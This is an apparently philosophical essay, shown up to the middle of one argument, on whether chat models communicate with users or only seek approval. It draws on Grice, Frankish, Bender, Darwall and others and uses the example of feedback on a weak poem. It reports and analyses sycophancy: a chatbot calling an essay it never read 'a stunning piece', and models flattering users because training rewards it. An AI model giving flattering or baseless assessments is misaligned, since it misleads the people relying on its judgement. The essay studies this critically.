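# Do language models address the people they talk to, or only optimise for approval?

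## The two accounts, and how a chat model comes to produce a reply

A chat model, such as OpenAI's ChatGPT or Anthropic's Claude, is a computer program that answers written messages in ordinary language. It uses a large language model, a network with billions of adjustable numbers that its developers have fitted to an enormous quantity of text. People ask these programs questions much as they would ask a colleague, and the replies read as if someone had written them for whoever asked. Philosophers, linguists and AI researchers disagree about whether that impression is right. To address someone here means at least to speak to a particular listener (the addressee) with the aim that this listener understand, but they also disagree about what else it requires.

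Suppose a user pastes a weak poem into a chat and asks what the model thinks of it. The rhymes are forced, and the last stanza explains what the first has already shown. The model replies warmly, praising the imagery and the feeling, and its only criticism is that the ending could perhaps be tighter.

On the address account, the model is telling this person that the poem has some merit and the ending needs work, and it has softened the message out of tact. On the approval account, the model produces whatever text is most likely to get a good rating, because training has tuned it to do so, and it tells the person nothing. Warmth with one small reservation is the kind of text that gets a good rating. Both accounts fit the same reply, so reading it more closely will not show which is correct.

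Stone and Stojnić (2026) discuss a real exchange of this kind in *Chatbots Output Meaningful (but Problematic) Language*. In 2025 the writer Amanda Guinzburg asked ChatGPT to help her choose essays to send to a literary agent, and gave it a link to the first. ChatGPT called the essay "a stunning piece" and praised its emotional clarity. It had not retrieved the essay, so the praise cannot have expressed a judgement of it. The poem is a harder case because the user pasted it in, so the model has the text.

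### How the reply comes about

A language model works on tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Given a stretch of text, it assigns every token in its vocabulary a probability of coming next. *From Tokens To Agents* (Barolo, 2026), a guide for researchers outside the field, gives the example of "The study found that", after which a model might put 8% on "participants", 6% on "women", 5% on "men" and the rest on thousands of other tokens. The software draws one token, adds it to the text and runs the model again, until the model produces a special token that marks the end. The model generates the reply to the poet in this way.

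Developers produce this ability by having the model predict each token in trillions of tokens of existing text from the ones before it, and adjusting the network to give the correct token a higher probability. The result is a base model, which has learned only to predict text, so it continues documents rather than following instructions. Given a poem and a request for an opinion, it might continue with another poem or with the rest of an imagined web forum.

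*The Persona Selection Model* (Marks, Lindsey and Olah, 2026), published by Anthropic, describes a base model completing a story in which Linda asks David for a job reference, not knowing that he wants the same job, and David writes a lukewarm one. The paper argues that predicting a plausible continuation of such a story requires the model to represent what each character believes and wants. If this is right, the model has some capacity to represent people before anyone has rated its replies.

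To get an assistant out of a base model, developers format the text as a transcript between a human and an "Assistant", put the user's message in the human's turn, and have the model complete the Assistant's. This works to some extent without further training. In 2021 Askell and colleagues did it by placing fourteen sample conversations before the user's own. Marks and colleagues conclude that users interact with the Assistant, which is something like a character in a story the model is writing, and that later training refines this character. On this view, the character is the one addressing the poet, if anyone is.

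The later training has two main stages. In the first, people write example dialogues with good answers, and developers train the model to predict those answers by the same method as before. Barolo puts the number of examples at roughly 13,000 for InstructGPT, an early system. Current systems often use millions, many of them written by other models. After this stage, the model answers questions instead of continuing the text, as the base model would have.

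The second stage is preference training. People compare several replies to the same message and rank them. Developers then train a separate network, the reward model, to predict those rankings. The chat model writes new replies, the reward model scores them, and the developers adjust the chat model to make high-scoring replies more probable. They limit these adjustments so that the model doesn't lose its command of language. The grader is the person, reward model or program that scores the replies.

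The approval account rests on this stage, so it matters whose approval the training rewards. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) lists several things that the company's scores reflect: whether answers are correct, helpful, safe and in line with its written rules for model behaviour, and whether users like them. Anthropic says the later training of Claude Opus 5, a 2026 model, aims at the values in a written constitution, but the company still pays workers to choose between replies. A good rating therefore doesn't necessarily mean that a reply would please the user. A grader who could see that the poem was weak might mark down a reply that gushed over it.

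The poet is not the grader either. Stone and Stojnić stress that reward models track the pooled preferences of paid raters, not the attitudes of the current user. Companies can train on users' ratings too, but those ratings affect later versions of the model, not the reply the poet is reading now.

The model gets its information about this particular poet from the conversation record. Frankish (2024) explains in *What are large language models doing?* that the software stores the chat and feeds all of it back to the model with each new message, up to a fixed limit. The network itself does not change during the conversation. If the poet mentioned at the start that the poem was for a grandmother's funeral, that fact can still affect the reply ten messages later, because the sentence is still in the record. Some products also add notes from earlier conversations.

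Many current models write out a passage of reasoning before they answer, which the interface hides or displays separately. According to Barolo, developers train models to do this by rewarding correct final answers to problems in mathematics, coding and logic. A model given the poem might write that the user sounds nervous and then consider how blunt to be, which looks much like a speaker thinking about a listener. Stone and Stojnić hold that the same reward model still guides which output is produced, and that the extra steps only make it more coherent. Their answer assumes that a model whose outputs are selected by reward cannot also intend to communicate, which a defender of the address account will not accept.

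Models can also act by writing structured requests, such as one for today's weather in Vienna. The software carries out the request and adds the result to the record. A system that takes many such steps towards a goal is called an agent. *Claude Fable 5.2*, Anthropic's product page for a current model, reports engineering work that runs for days and the coordination of more than a thousand subordinate agents.

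Frankish holds one of the best-known versions of the view that models do not really talk to anyone. He credits chat models with many beliefs but only one desire, which is to play what he calls the chat game by producing replies that are cooperative by the standards of human conversation. On his view, they do not want to inform or comfort the people they talk to. He concedes that we might say the same of people if we had only their talk to go on, but people's talk is tied to much other behaviour that makes sense only if they want more than to keep talking. AI agents now show some of that other behaviour. An agent that warns a user about a faulty file and then repairs it is harder to describe as merely making a move in a conversation. Frankish also argues that a model has no needs which communicating could serve. That argument still stands, because it does not depend on whether models do anything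 besides talk.

### Four things that address might require

People who ask whether a model addresses its user have different requirements in mind. In rising order of demand, address might take:

- (a) fitting the reply to the listener;
- (b) aiming at the listener's understanding;
- (c) intending the listener to recognise that aim;
- (d) treating the listener as someone to whom one is answerable.

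Simple methods can achieve some degree of fit. A bank's form letter fits its reader a little when it inserts the right name. In *Can AI and humans genuinely communicate?*, Bonard recalls ELIZA, Joseph Weizenbaum's program of the 1960s, which swapped pronouns to turn a user's remark about being brought by a boyfriend into "YOUR BOYFRIEND MADE YOU COME HERE". Present models go far beyond that. In *They Infer What You Meant*, Kwon (2026) studied messages in which a person shares something they have made or written, and tested whether the model registers if the person wants it recognised or evaluated. A simple classifier could detect this from the internal activity of all six models in the study, and from that of their base versions, so preference training did not create the information. Yet three of the six did not act on it by default. A model might therefore carry the information that the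 poet hopes for recognition and still return a line-by-line critique. "Fit" thus covers two separate things, having information about a listener and using it.

Requirement (b) concerns the purpose of the fit. Suppose the poet answers, "So the ending is the best part?" A speaker aiming for understanding would correct the misunderstanding, even if that spoiled the mood, whereas a system optimised only to please the user might not.

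For (c), Bonard adapts a pair of cases from the philosopher Paul Grice. In the first, Ludo secretly leaves Merel's handkerchief near the scene of a murder so that the detective will suspect Merel. Ludo intends to change the detective's mind but has not communicated with the detective, because the plan works only if the intention stays hidden. In the second, the detective asks who did it, and Ludo looks the detective in the eye and throws down what they both know to be Merel's handkerchief. For Grice, a speaker means something to someone only when the intention is open, as it is here. Similarly, a model could tell the poet that the last stanza should go, or it could praise the other stanzas so heavily that the poet cuts the last one without suspecting that this was the point.

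Requirement (d) comes from work on assertion, the act of stating something as true. In the talk *Meaningful Interaction with Unreal Speakers?*, the computational linguist Schlangen (2025) treats assertion as a commitment. The listener may demand reasons, and a speaker who had none faces consequences, from mild annoyance to the loss of status or freedom. Schlangen argues that a speaker who cannot face consequences makes no commitment, and concludes that chatbots do not assert.

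A model could meet some of these requirements and miss others, so "Does the model address the poet?" may have a different answer for each one. Leighton, in *Do LLMs Speak?*, argues that models respond to the norms of conversation, since they adjust and repair what they have said when someone challenges them. But in Leighton's view they do not own those norms, since they do not treat their claims as commitments for which others can hold them to account. Leighton would ask in what senses, and for which purposes, models take part in language, instead of whether they "really" speak. A speaker can also meet a later requirement without meeting an earlier one. For example, a bank is answerable to its customer for what a form letter says, even if nobody at the bank had that customer in mind.

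Whether models are conscious is a separate question. Frankish ascribes beliefs and desires to a system when doing so predicts its behaviour, and explicitly says that this does not assume conscious thought. Chalmers, in *What We Talk to When We Talk to Language Models*, similarly describes the things users talk to as "quasi-agents" with "quasi-beliefs and quasi-desires". Someone can also be conscious without addressing anyone, as when a person mutters alone in a kitchen. The two questions are hard to separate only at (d), because Schlangen traces answerability to being an individual with reasons to care for itself. Anyone who thinks that only a conscious being can have such reasons will want to settle consciousness first.

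### Who disagrees, and why it matters

Hattiangadi and Schoubye give the strongest denial among philosophers of language in *The Outputs of Large Language Models are Meaningless* (2025). They argue that models lack even implicit communicative intentions, which a speaker may have without being able to put them into words, and that without these the outputs do not have the words' ordinary meanings. In 2021, the linguist Emily Bender and colleagues took the related view that the apparent intent in such text comes from the reader's own habits of interpretation.

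Stone and Stojnić agree that models probably lack communicative intentions but deny that meaning depends on them. In one example, a doctor points at a hospital room and orders medication for the patient inside, unaware that two patients have swapped rooms. A nurse who medicates the patient in that room follows what the doctor said, but not what the doctor had in mind. Words can carry a meaning that their producer did not intend, so "it's a stunning piece" can be false of an essay even if no one meant it. Stone and Stojnić set aside what they consider the harder question, whether the model itself means anything by what it tells the poet.

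AI laboratories mostly assume that their models' replies mean something, since a company that trains a model to be honest has to assume that its replies can be true or false. Marks and colleagues go further and think it makes sense to talk about the Assistant's beliefs and goals, as one would about those of a character in a novel. Cognitive scientists debate whether models track what their listeners believe or rely on shallow cues in the text.

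Which account is right affects how far the poet can trust the reply. Suppose the poet is deciding whether to send the poem to a magazine. If the reply addresses the poet, its warmth is evidence about the poem, and the poet can allow for tact as one would with a friend. On the approval account, the warmth is evidence of what graders tend to reward, and it bears on the poem only to the extent that those graders could tell good verse from bad and cared about the difference. Schlangen adds that people who repeat what a chatbot produced must answer for it alone, often without having expected to, because they can't pass a challenge back to it as they could to a person whose assertion they had relied on.

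## Communicative intention: whether a model can mean something to someone

Paul Grice's short article *Meaning* (1957) still sets the terms for this question. Grice wanted to know what a speaker does in meaning something, as opposed to what words mean in a dictionary. On the usual reading of the definition, a speaker means something by an utterance if the speaker produces it intending

1. that a listener respond in some way, for example by coming to believe something;
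2. that the listener recognise this intention;
3. that the listener respond in that way at least partly because of recognising it.

A speaker who meets all three clauses has a communicative intention. Ludo, who secretly planted the handkerchief for the detective, does not meet the second, because Ludo wanted the intention to stay hidden.

Grice isolates the third clause with another pair of cases. In the first, someone shows Mr X a photograph of Mr Y being too familiar with Mrs X. The person's intention makes no difference, because Mr X would have drawn the same conclusion just as readily if he had found the photograph on the floor. In the second, the same person draws the scene and gives Mr X the drawing. The drawing is no evidence to Mr X unless he thinks the person wants to inform him and isn't just doodling. Grice concludes that only the drawing means something in the sense that matters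 for communication.

The third clause causes problems even when applied to human speakers. A critic who tells the poet that the last stanza repeats the first is inviting the poet to look. If the poet looks and agrees, the belief rests on the poem, much as Mr X's belief rests on the photograph, yet the critic has surely told the poet something. Grice later discussed a similar case, in which a speaker sets out an argument and wants the listener to be convinced by it. Some of Grice's successors therefore drop the third clause and keep the requirement of openness.

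In another of Grice's later examples, an examinee answers "1815" when asked for the date of Waterloo. The examinee means that the battle took place in 1815, but is not trying to teach the examiner anything. Grice revised his account to allow that a speaker may intend only for the listener to think the speaker believes what they say. The examinee wants marks and still means the answer, so wanting a grader's approval does not stop a speaker from meaning what they say.

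A diary seems to have no listener unless the writer counts as one. Frankish holds that people who talk to themselves treat themselves as the hearer, for instance to bolster their confidence. Hattiangadi and Schoubye similarly require only that a writer have some belief about how other people, or the writer's future self, will interpret the words.

A recorded airport announcement has no speaker when it plays, and nobody at the airport was thinking of the passengers who now hear it when they recorded it. Still, the staff set up the system so that anyone who hears that a flight is boarding at gate 12 will believe it because the announcement comes from the airport. Stone and Stojnić describe automatic signs at railway stations in much the same way. Engineers designed the signs to put incoming data into words, so the signs' meaning can come from the engineers' purposes. Stone and Stojnić argue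 that chatbots differ because no designer decided that a given reply should express a given piece of information. The model's reply to the poet therefore cannot get its intention from the company that built the model. If anyone intended the poet to think that the ending needs work, it was the model, or the character that some take to be the real speaker.

The poet can check the criticism of the ending against the poem, as Mr X could rely on the photograph. Praise for the poem's feeling is more like the drawing, since it carries weight only if it reflects an opinion. The poet will probably assume that it does, but Grice's clauses concern what the speaker intends, so the poet's assumption satisfies none of them.

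### The stochastic parrot

The best-known argument that language models don't mean anything by their words comes from *On the Dangers of Stochastic Parrots* (2021), by Emily Bender and colleagues. They use "stochastic parrot" for a system that strings words together based on how likely they are to occur together, without reference to what they mean. The argument runs roughly as follows.

1. To mean something to someone, a speaker needs a communicative intention, and to form one the speaker needs some idea of the listener's state of mind.
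2. A language model learns only which forms of words tend to follow which.
3. A system that has learned only this has no communicative intention and no model of its reader.
4. So a language model means nothing to its reader, who supplies the apparent meaning.

The second premise fairly describes what base-model training rewards, but it doesn't settle what a network must learn to do well in that training. Predicting a lukewarm job reference may require the network to represent what its writer wants. Kwon's finding that models carry information about whether a user hopes for recognition or evaluation also makes it hard to claim that they have no model of the reader.

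In a related argument, Landgrebe and Smith hold that children must already know a great deal, such as the difference between an object and a process, before they can learn a language. Because the networks behind chat models start with none of this knowledge, Landgrebe and Smith conclude that the networks cannot acquire what genuine communication requires. Bonard replies that this does not follow, because even if children must have the knowledge first, a network might acquire it from the training text.

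But a model can represent intentions without having any. Jacob Andreas argues in *Language Models as Agent Models* (2022) that models can infer the beliefs, desires and communicative intentions of a text's hypothetical author. A model starts out uncommitted to any particular set of beliefs, and each word it generates narrows down what such an author could believe and want. A novelist who writes a swindler's letter represents an intention to deceive without wanting to deceive anyone. The model might likewise represent an adviser who wants to help the poet, without having that aim itself. This possibility supports the parrot argument's conclusion better than the argument's own third premise does.

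Stone and Stojnić offer another defence, based on the difference between intentions and preferences. On the theories they follow, someone who forms an intention makes a commitment and then mostly ignores options that conflict with it, even when one of them would be better. Preference training instead gives a model a tendency to produce texts that score well. Those texts need not consistently convey any particular message, since the scoring might simply favour certain words. Stone and Stojnić imagine a user who asks which of two answers is right and leans towards the first. A flattering system says "Yes" and then gives the right answer, whichever of the two it is.

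The example doesn't quite support them, because this system gives the correct answer both times. So a system can favour the word "Yes" and still reliably convey the truth. More generally, even if training does not guarantee intentions, trained models could still have them.

Stability is a better test of communicative intention. According to *A Philosophical Introduction to Language Models* (2024), communicative intentions are fairly determinate, last over time and fit with the agent's other attitudes, while models may achieve only brief coordination within one session. Requiring an intention to last long seems too strict, since someone who tells a stranger the time has an intention that lasts a few seconds. The requirement that it fit with other attitudes is harder to dismiss. Suppose a model criticises the ending of a poem, the poet objects without giving a reason, and the model then calls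 the ending the strongest part. The poem has not changed, so it is hard to say what the model was trying to get across with its criticism.

### Frankish's chat game

Frankish reaches a similar conclusion from a theory of mind under which machines much more easily count as having beliefs and desires. He follows the philosopher Daniel Dennett in ascribing beliefs and desires wherever they predict behaviour. Dennett adds the condition that no simpler description predicts the behaviour equally well.

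To see whether chatbots qualify, Frankish questioned ChatGPT 3.5 about the novelist Honoré de Balzac. It answered that Balzac had married in Berdychiv, in Ukraine. It went on to say that he was not in Rome on his wedding day, that his bride was in Berdychiv too, and that a reader called Sally who wanted to see where her favourite author married should go there. A database could have returned the name of the town. To predict the whole series of answers, Frankish argues, one has to credit the model with the belief that Balzac married in Berdychiv and with some grasp of what a wedding involves. (In another trial it answered Paris, so its grip on the fact was not firm.)

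A belief alone moves nobody to speak, so Frankish then asks what the model wants. His argument against communicative desires has four premises.

1. An interpreter should ascribe to a system the desires that it ought to have, given its needs.
2. Needs belong to beings that keep themselves alive and reproduce, and people want to communicate because such beings depend on one another.
3. A language model is not a being of this kind, so it has no needs that informing or comforting anyone would serve.
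4. A single desire, to play the chat game, predicts a model's replies as well as any richer set of desires would.

The chat game has one player, who receives text from an unknown source. A reply counts as cooperative if it is informative, truthful, relevant and clear. Users can adjust the rules, for example by asking for verse. Frankish compares the player to a chess computer. Its opponent can predict its moves by supposing that it wants to capture a bishop, but has no reason to suppose that it enjoys chess or the thrill of competition. The simplest motive to ascribe to it is a desire to play chess.

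Frankish says that the chess computer has no needs but attributes a desire to it anyway, which makes it an awkward example for someone who derives desires from needs. The attribution is justified because it helps to predict the computer's moves. Other definitions of desire don't involve needs. *AI Wellbeing* (2025) cites the philosopher Robert Stalnaker, for whom desiring something is being disposed to act in ways that would tend to bring it about if one's beliefs were true. If the model's replies would tend to leave the poet understanding what is wrong with the ending, and would change if they stopped having that effect, then by Stalnaker's definition the model desires that the poet understand.

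Frankish could reply that communicative desires originate in needs. People inform strangers even when they gain nothing by it, as when someone runs after a passer-by who has dropped a glove, but on this view they do so because they belong to a species that survives by cooperating. This is a plausible history of human desires, but it does not rule out other processes that could produce them, and training is an obvious candidate.

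A thought experiment in Mandelkern and Linzen (2023), *Do Language Models' Words Refer?*, helps to separate needs from behaviour. Izzy has lived since birth in a sensory deprivation chamber, and the only contact with the world is a screen that responds to brainwaves. Izzy gradually learns to use it well, and sends messages such as "Get me out of here!" Mandelkern and Linzen are interested in whether Izzy's words refer to things outside, and they expect most people to accept Izzy as a member of our speech community. Izzy only exchanges text, so if Izzy communicates, a speaker can communicate without any other behaviour. But Izzy is alive and badly needs to get out. Anyone who thinks that Izzy communicates and a chat model doesn't must explain the difference by Izzy's needs or by something else about Izzy, such as consciousness.

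The remaining claim is that the chat game predicts everything a model does. It certainly predicts the Balzac answers, but so does the rival hypothesis that the model wanted Frankish to know where Balzac married. The transcript is good evidence of a belief, but it doesn't show which of the two desires the model had.

Frankish allows the model other desires that serve its main one, but only desires to produce particular pieces of text. He is more generous to the chess computer, which can want a bishop as a means of playing well. In the same way, a model could want the poet to understand that the ending is weak, because conveying this is part of a good reply. Grice's clauses put no limit on why a speaker wants the listener to understand. A tax adviser who explains a rule only for the fee still means what they say. So a model could mean something to the poet as a way of playing the chat game.

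Frankish might object that the bishop is on the board, whereas the poet's understanding is not part of the text. Whether this objection works depends on what counts as winning. If replies need only look cooperative, then confusion that never shows in the conversation doesn't count against the player. If they have to be true, clear and informative enough for this particular person, a good player must keep track of what the person has understood, because that determines how much is enough. Chess has no such requirement, since a checkmate counts whether or not the opponent understands it.

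On the first version, playing the game clearly differs from cooperating. Suppose the poet thanks the model, cuts the wrong stanza and pastes in the new draft. A system that aims only to look cooperative could praise the revision, while one that wants the poet to understand would point out the mistake. On the second version, both systems would point it out, and they would differ only in why they want to inform the poet. Frankish's wording fits either version. His rules include truthfulness, which supports the second, but his conclusion that models never inform or advise anyone depends on the first.

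### What acting through tools changes

Frankish does not treat people as players of the chat game because their talk is tied to so much other behaviour. That reason now applies in part to models that act through tools. Connolly's *Conversations with Chatbots* describes an experiment in which Park and colleagues used language models to run the inhabitants of a simulated town. With only a few prompts, the inhabitants passed on information, arranged to meet at particular times and organised events together. If one inhabitant tells another when a gathering starts and both then go to it, a desire to play the chat game is no longer enough to predict what they do.

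An agent that repairs a faulty file may want the file to work and not care whether anyone knows, so the repair alone is not evidence of a desire to communicate. The evidence would be stronger if the agent reported the fault, waited for the user's answer before deleting anything, and tried a second channel when its first message got no reply. Wanting the user to know about the fault would explain all three steps.

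Frankish could enlarge the game to include tool use, and say that the agent is only playing at being an assistant. But then one could say that any conscientious employee is only playing at having a job. The enlarged game also needs rules for every kind of action an assistant might take, so it loses the simplicity that made the chat game attractive.

Goldstein and Levinstein, in *Does ChatGPT Have a Mind?*, argue that language models meet the main conditions that several theories set for having internal representations, but they find the evidence about stable dispositions to act inconclusive. Their preprint dates from 2024, when agents were far less capable. Some agents now work for days on a single project, which gives researchers a better chance to look for such dispositions, including any disposition to make sure that a user has understood.

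### Weaker kinds of intention and belief

Several philosophers have tried to describe what models do in terms less demanding than Grice's. Mandelkern and Linzen begin with the reference of single words. In their example, Luke knows nothing about the mathematician Giuseppe Peano except what he read in one mistaken article, and he texts a friend that Peano proved arithmetic to be incomplete. Kurt Gödel proved this, but Luke has still said something false about Peano and nothing about Gödel. His word refers to Peano because of its history in the community from which he picked it up. If ants happened to trace the same sentence in the sand, it would have no such history and so would not refer to anyone. A language model trained on the article Luke read seems more like Luke than like the ants.

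A sceptic may reply that a speaker must also intend the word to refer. Mandelkern and Linzen accept that this might be so, but argue that the intention would have to be minimal, because small children refer to things without being able to explain what reference is. At most, children implicitly intend to use a word as the people around them use it. Mandelkern and Linzen leave open whether models can have even this intention, and ask only that nobody hold models to a higher standard than children.

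Even if a model had the lightweight intention, this would do little to show that it addresses anyone. The intention connects the word "Peano" to Peano, but it is not directed at a listener, and someone alone in a room could have it. The model would still have to meet all three of Grice's clauses. Mandelkern and Linzen also set aside whether the model itself, as opposed to its words, refers to Peano.

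Chalmers proposes new terms for discussing models without first deciding whether they have minds. A system quasi-believes something if its behaviour can be interpreted as that of a system that believes it, and quasi-desires work the same way. Congdon (2025), in *On and Contra Chalmers on LLM Interlocutors*, points out that interpretivists such as Dennett define belief itself this way, word for word. Their definition is a theory of what belief is, whereas Chalmers is only stipulating what a new word means. Congdon's example of quasi-belief is Claude, which appears to quasi-believe that animal welfare matters.

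One could say that a model quasi-intends the poet to see that the ending is weak if its behaviour fits that interpretation. This would be useful for describing experiments, but it can't settle the dispute because both sides could agree that it was true. Frankish would drop the "quasi" wherever the interpretation predicts the model's behaviour well, while someone who thinks that intentions require consciousness would keep it however the model behaved.

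Connolly starts from the listener's side of a conversation. Grice's theory of implicature, which explains how people convey more than they literally say, holds that a speaker can hint at something only if the listener supposes that the speaker believes it. After a long and boring film, Connolly told a chatbot, "I was delighted when the credits started rolling," and it replied as one would to someone who had disliked the film. If chatbots have no beliefs, the chatbot supposed nothing, so on this theory Connolly hinted at nothing. The same would be true of the poet who tried to hint that the poem was written in grief. It is odd that whether the poet succeeds in hinting should depend on the inner life of a program that gives a fitting answer either way.

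Connolly sets out several ways to avoid this result without choosing between them. In one, Mitchell Green and Jan Michel replace intentions with objectives. Speakers can intend only what they think is within their power, but they can have an objective without thinking so, and perhaps without being conscious. A model might then have the objective that the poet believe the ending is weak, which meets a weakened form of Grice's first clause. Green and Michel deliberately leave out the aim that the listener recognise the speaker's aim, so the second and third clauses have no counterpart. In another, Fintan Mallory treats the exchange as a knowing fiction in which users respond as if the chatbot had asserted something. This fits how some people use chatbots, but it gives up the claim that the model tells them anything.

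Bonard would rather keep Grice's standard and test by experiment whether models meet it. He proposes identifying which mental capacities are sufficient for human communication, working out which experiments would reveal them in behaviour, and then running those experiments on an AI system. This doesn't require understanding the network's inner workings, just as we can know that people communicate without understanding the brain. In one of Bonard's examples, someone asks Pauline whether Joe brought beer to the party, and she answers, "He forgot his wallet." ChatGPT-3.5 correctly explained that Joe probably had not brought any.

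Bonard warns that a single success like this could be luck or a trick. Working out what Pauline meant is also a listener's skill, while Grice's definition concerns speakers. A good test would also have to check whether a model shapes its own messages so that the reader can see their purpose. Even passing that test would show only that the model has this capacity, not that it used it in the reply to the poet.

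### Sentences that mean something when no speaker does

Even if the model intends nothing, as the sceptics claim, philosophers disagree about whether the sentence on the poet's screen means anything.

Hattiangadi and Schoubye argue that language models do not mean anything by what they say, because meaning requires a speaker's intentions and models have none of the right kind. To show that meaning requires intentions, they imagine that Sita sees something stuck in a window and says, "A bat is stuck in the window." She thinks it is the animal, but everyone else can see that it is a piece of sports equipment and takes her to be talking about that. Hattiangadi and Schoubye expect most people to judge that what she said was false, which would mean that her intention determined which kind of bat she was talking about.

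Stone and Stojnić argue the opposite, using slips of the tongue. A quiz contestant means to say that cats belong to the family Felidae, but says "rats" instead. The answer is false and loses the point, although the contestant didn't intend to say "rats". On their theory, which word a speaker has used depends on the item that the speaker's mental vocabulary supplied and on that item's history in the language. The word has its ordinary meaning, whatever the speaker had in mind. The theory can also accommodate Sita, provided that her mental vocabulary supplied the word for the animal. The two sides could therefore agree about her and still disagree about whether intention is what matters.

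Hattiangadi and Schoubye's case that models lack communicative intentions rests partly on how models process text. They say that a model encodes "bat" as the same string of numbers whether the word stands for the animal or the equipment, so nothing inside the model could determine which one it means. But the encoding is the same only at the first stage of processing. Stone and Stojnić explain that later stages adjust the numbers for each word according to the words around it. "Racket" near "tennis" ends up with different numbers from "racket" near "din", and researchers have found that models distinguish quite fine shades of meaning in this way. The argument from ambiguity therefore fails, though a model that distinguishes two senses of a word might still intend neither.

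Another, more general argument of theirs starts from a possible community whose language has the same grammar and word patterns as English, but whose words mean entirely different things. A model trained on its texts would end up with the same numbers as a model trained on English. Hattiangadi and Schoubye infer that models respond to statistical patterns and never to meaning. Mandelkern and Linzen's theory predicts such a case, since it makes meaning depend on a word's history as well as on what is inside the speaker. In a thought experiment by Hilary Putnam, two people on different planets use "water" for different substances, because different substances fill their lakes, even though neither person can tell the two apart. Two identical models could likewise use the same word for different things.

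The thought experiment is a stronger objection to Lederman and Mahowald's *Are Language Models More Like Libraries or Like Librarians?* (2024), which defends the idea that a model's text could inherit its meaning from what people wrote, as a photocopy does. If a page about Shakespeare blew into a faulty copier, the copies would still be about Shakespeare, though nobody meant to make them. For sentences that no person has written before, Lederman and Mahowald add that the model must be sensitive to whether its training text is intelligible, so that the words are not combined merely by chance. Hattiangadi and Schoubye reply that models are sensitive only to patterns that usually accompany intelligible text.

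Lederman and Mahowald themselves think that names invented by a model pose a difficulty for the photocopier view. When someone asked GPT-4 to rename a historical figure, it wrote about "Marion Starlight", who took part in the French Revolution and the Reign of Terror and died in the reaction that followed. The name appears to refer to Robespierre, but it cannot have inherited that reference from an earlier text, because none used it for him. An intention to refer to Robespierre would explain it, and Lederman and Mahowald think that anyone who accepts a theory like Dennett's should count this as some evidence that models have intentions. Stone and Stojnić reply by imagining a friend who plays the same game but muddles the history and is really thinking of Paul Barras, another politician of the time. The description still fits Robespierre, so they think the text is about him. If they are right,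 the example is not evidence that either the friend or GPT-4 intended to refer to Robespierre.

On the narrower question of whether the sentence itself has meaning, Stone and Stojnić have the stronger case. They can explain why a chatbot's claim about an essay is false without supposing that anyone meant it, and their account of human slips does not depend on any view about machines. Hattiangadi and Schoubye have to say that readers pretend a competent speaker produced the output, and so give it "ersatz meaning". Both accept that people can learn a good deal this way. If someone asks a chatbot which mammals can fly and the answer includes "bat", the reader sensibly takes the word to mean the animal, because only that interpretation makes the answer relevant and true.

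The two positions disagree mainly about what the reply is, and less about what the poet can do with it. On Stone and Stojnić's view, "the ending could be tighter" makes a claim about the poem, which can be true even if the model did not mean it. On the other view, the poet supplies the claim and then checks it. Hattiangadi and Schoubye add that if models assert nothing, their outputs are not testimony, so a poet who learns something from the reply has not learned it by taking anyone's word for it. Stone and Stojnić's theory does not show that the poet can take the model's word either, because they leave open whether the model itself means what its sentences mean.

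## Second-person address: respect for the listener and answerability

If a friend tells the poet that the poem is ready to send out, the poet can take the friend's word for it, and can complain on later learning that the friend never read past the first stanza. Grice's definition doesn't account for this complaint because it covers only what a speaker intends, and a speaker could have all the right intentions without owing the listener anything. Some philosophers think that talking to someone also involves a relation in which speaker and addressee can make claims on each other. On their view, a system that cannot enter that relation cannot fully address anyone, however well its words fit.

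### Bakhtin, Darwall and Habermas on address

In *Speech Genres and Other Late Essays*, the Russian literary theorist Mikhail Bakhtin (1986) treats the listener as part of what makes something an utterance. "The ending could be tighter" is only a sentence in a grammar exercise, where it has no author or addressee, but it becomes an utterance when a critic writes it to the poet. Bakhtin calls an utterance's quality of being directed to someone "addressivity". The addressee may be a friend, a profession or an indefinite other, but speakers always shape what they say around the response they expect. They consider what the listener knows and believes, and answer objections in advance. Bakhtin quotes Gogol's remark that a smooth talker speaks differently to a landowner with 200 serfs than to one with 300.

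Bakhtin treats anticipating a listener's reaction as part of address, so a model that fits its reply to the poet's likely reaction shows one feature of address. But he also assumes that an utterance has an author who expects an answer. A phrase like "your poem" doesn't prove that the model is such an author, because Bakhtin holds that grammatical forms of address acquire addressivity only within an actual utterance.

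In *Law and the Second-Person Standpoint*, the American philosopher Stephen Darwall (2007) imagines one person standing on another's foot. If the victim whimpers, the other may move out of sympathy. The reason for moving is then that pain is bad, and anyone able to stop the pain has that reason, even if the victim has not addressed anybody. The victim might instead say "Get off my foot." This gives a different kind of reason, one that depends on the victim's authority to make the demand. Darwall calls it a second-personal reason. Someone who accepts it also accepts that the victim is entitled to complain if they do not move. They are answerable to the victim, and owe the demand at least some consideration even if they do not comply.

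Darwall also describes someone who carefully avoids stepping on people's feet but denies that anyone has the authority to demand this. This person keeps the rule perfectly, but keeping it shows no respect for anyone. Similarly, a model might be honest with the poet because it was trained to be, without treating the poet as someone entitled to honesty.

A question can also make a claim on the person asked. In 3:AM's interview *from the second person*, Darwall says that an interviewer who asks a question presupposes the standing to ask it and expects the other person to treat the question itself as a reason to answer. People who only overhear the question may not be part of this relation. On this account, the poet who asks for an opinion has a claim to an answer that a grader who later reads the transcript lacks.

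The German philosopher Jürgen Habermas (1929–2026) distinguished strategic from communicative action, a contrast that bears directly on approval. As the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's article *Jürgen Habermas* explains, people act strategically when they pursue their own success by working on each other's desires and fears. They act communicatively when they coordinate on the basis of reasons that both sides can freely accept. A speaker who acts communicatively claims, usually without saying so, that the statement is true, appropriate to make and sincere, and commits to justifying these claims if challenged.

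A critic who praises a poem to get an invitation from the poet acts strategically. People who act communicatively also have goals, so wanting something does not by itself make speech strategic. The distinction depends on how the speaker pursues the goal. A model trained to win approval could still act communicatively if it won approval by giving the poet reasons that the poet was free to check and reject.

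### Almotahari's argument from respect

Almotahari (2025), in *Cooperative Speech, Semantic Competence, and AI*, combines Darwall's ideas with Grice's account of conversation to argue that present models cannot assert anything. His central notion is discursive respect. A speaker has discursive respect for a conversational partner if the speaker is disposed to give the partner's goal in the conversation its proper weight when deciding what to say, and to act accordingly. If the poet wants to know whether to submit the poem to a magazine, a critic with discursive respect will try to say something relevant, informative and true about that. The critic need not admire the poet. The argument has six steps:

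1. Being a cooperative speaker requires discursive respect.
2. Present language models are incapable of discursive respect.
3. So present language models are incapable of cooperative speech.
4. To make an assertion, a speaker must be able to transmit knowledge in the way that fully successful assertions do.
5. Being able to transmit knowledge in that way requires being able to speak cooperatively.
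6. Therefore present language models cannot make assertions.

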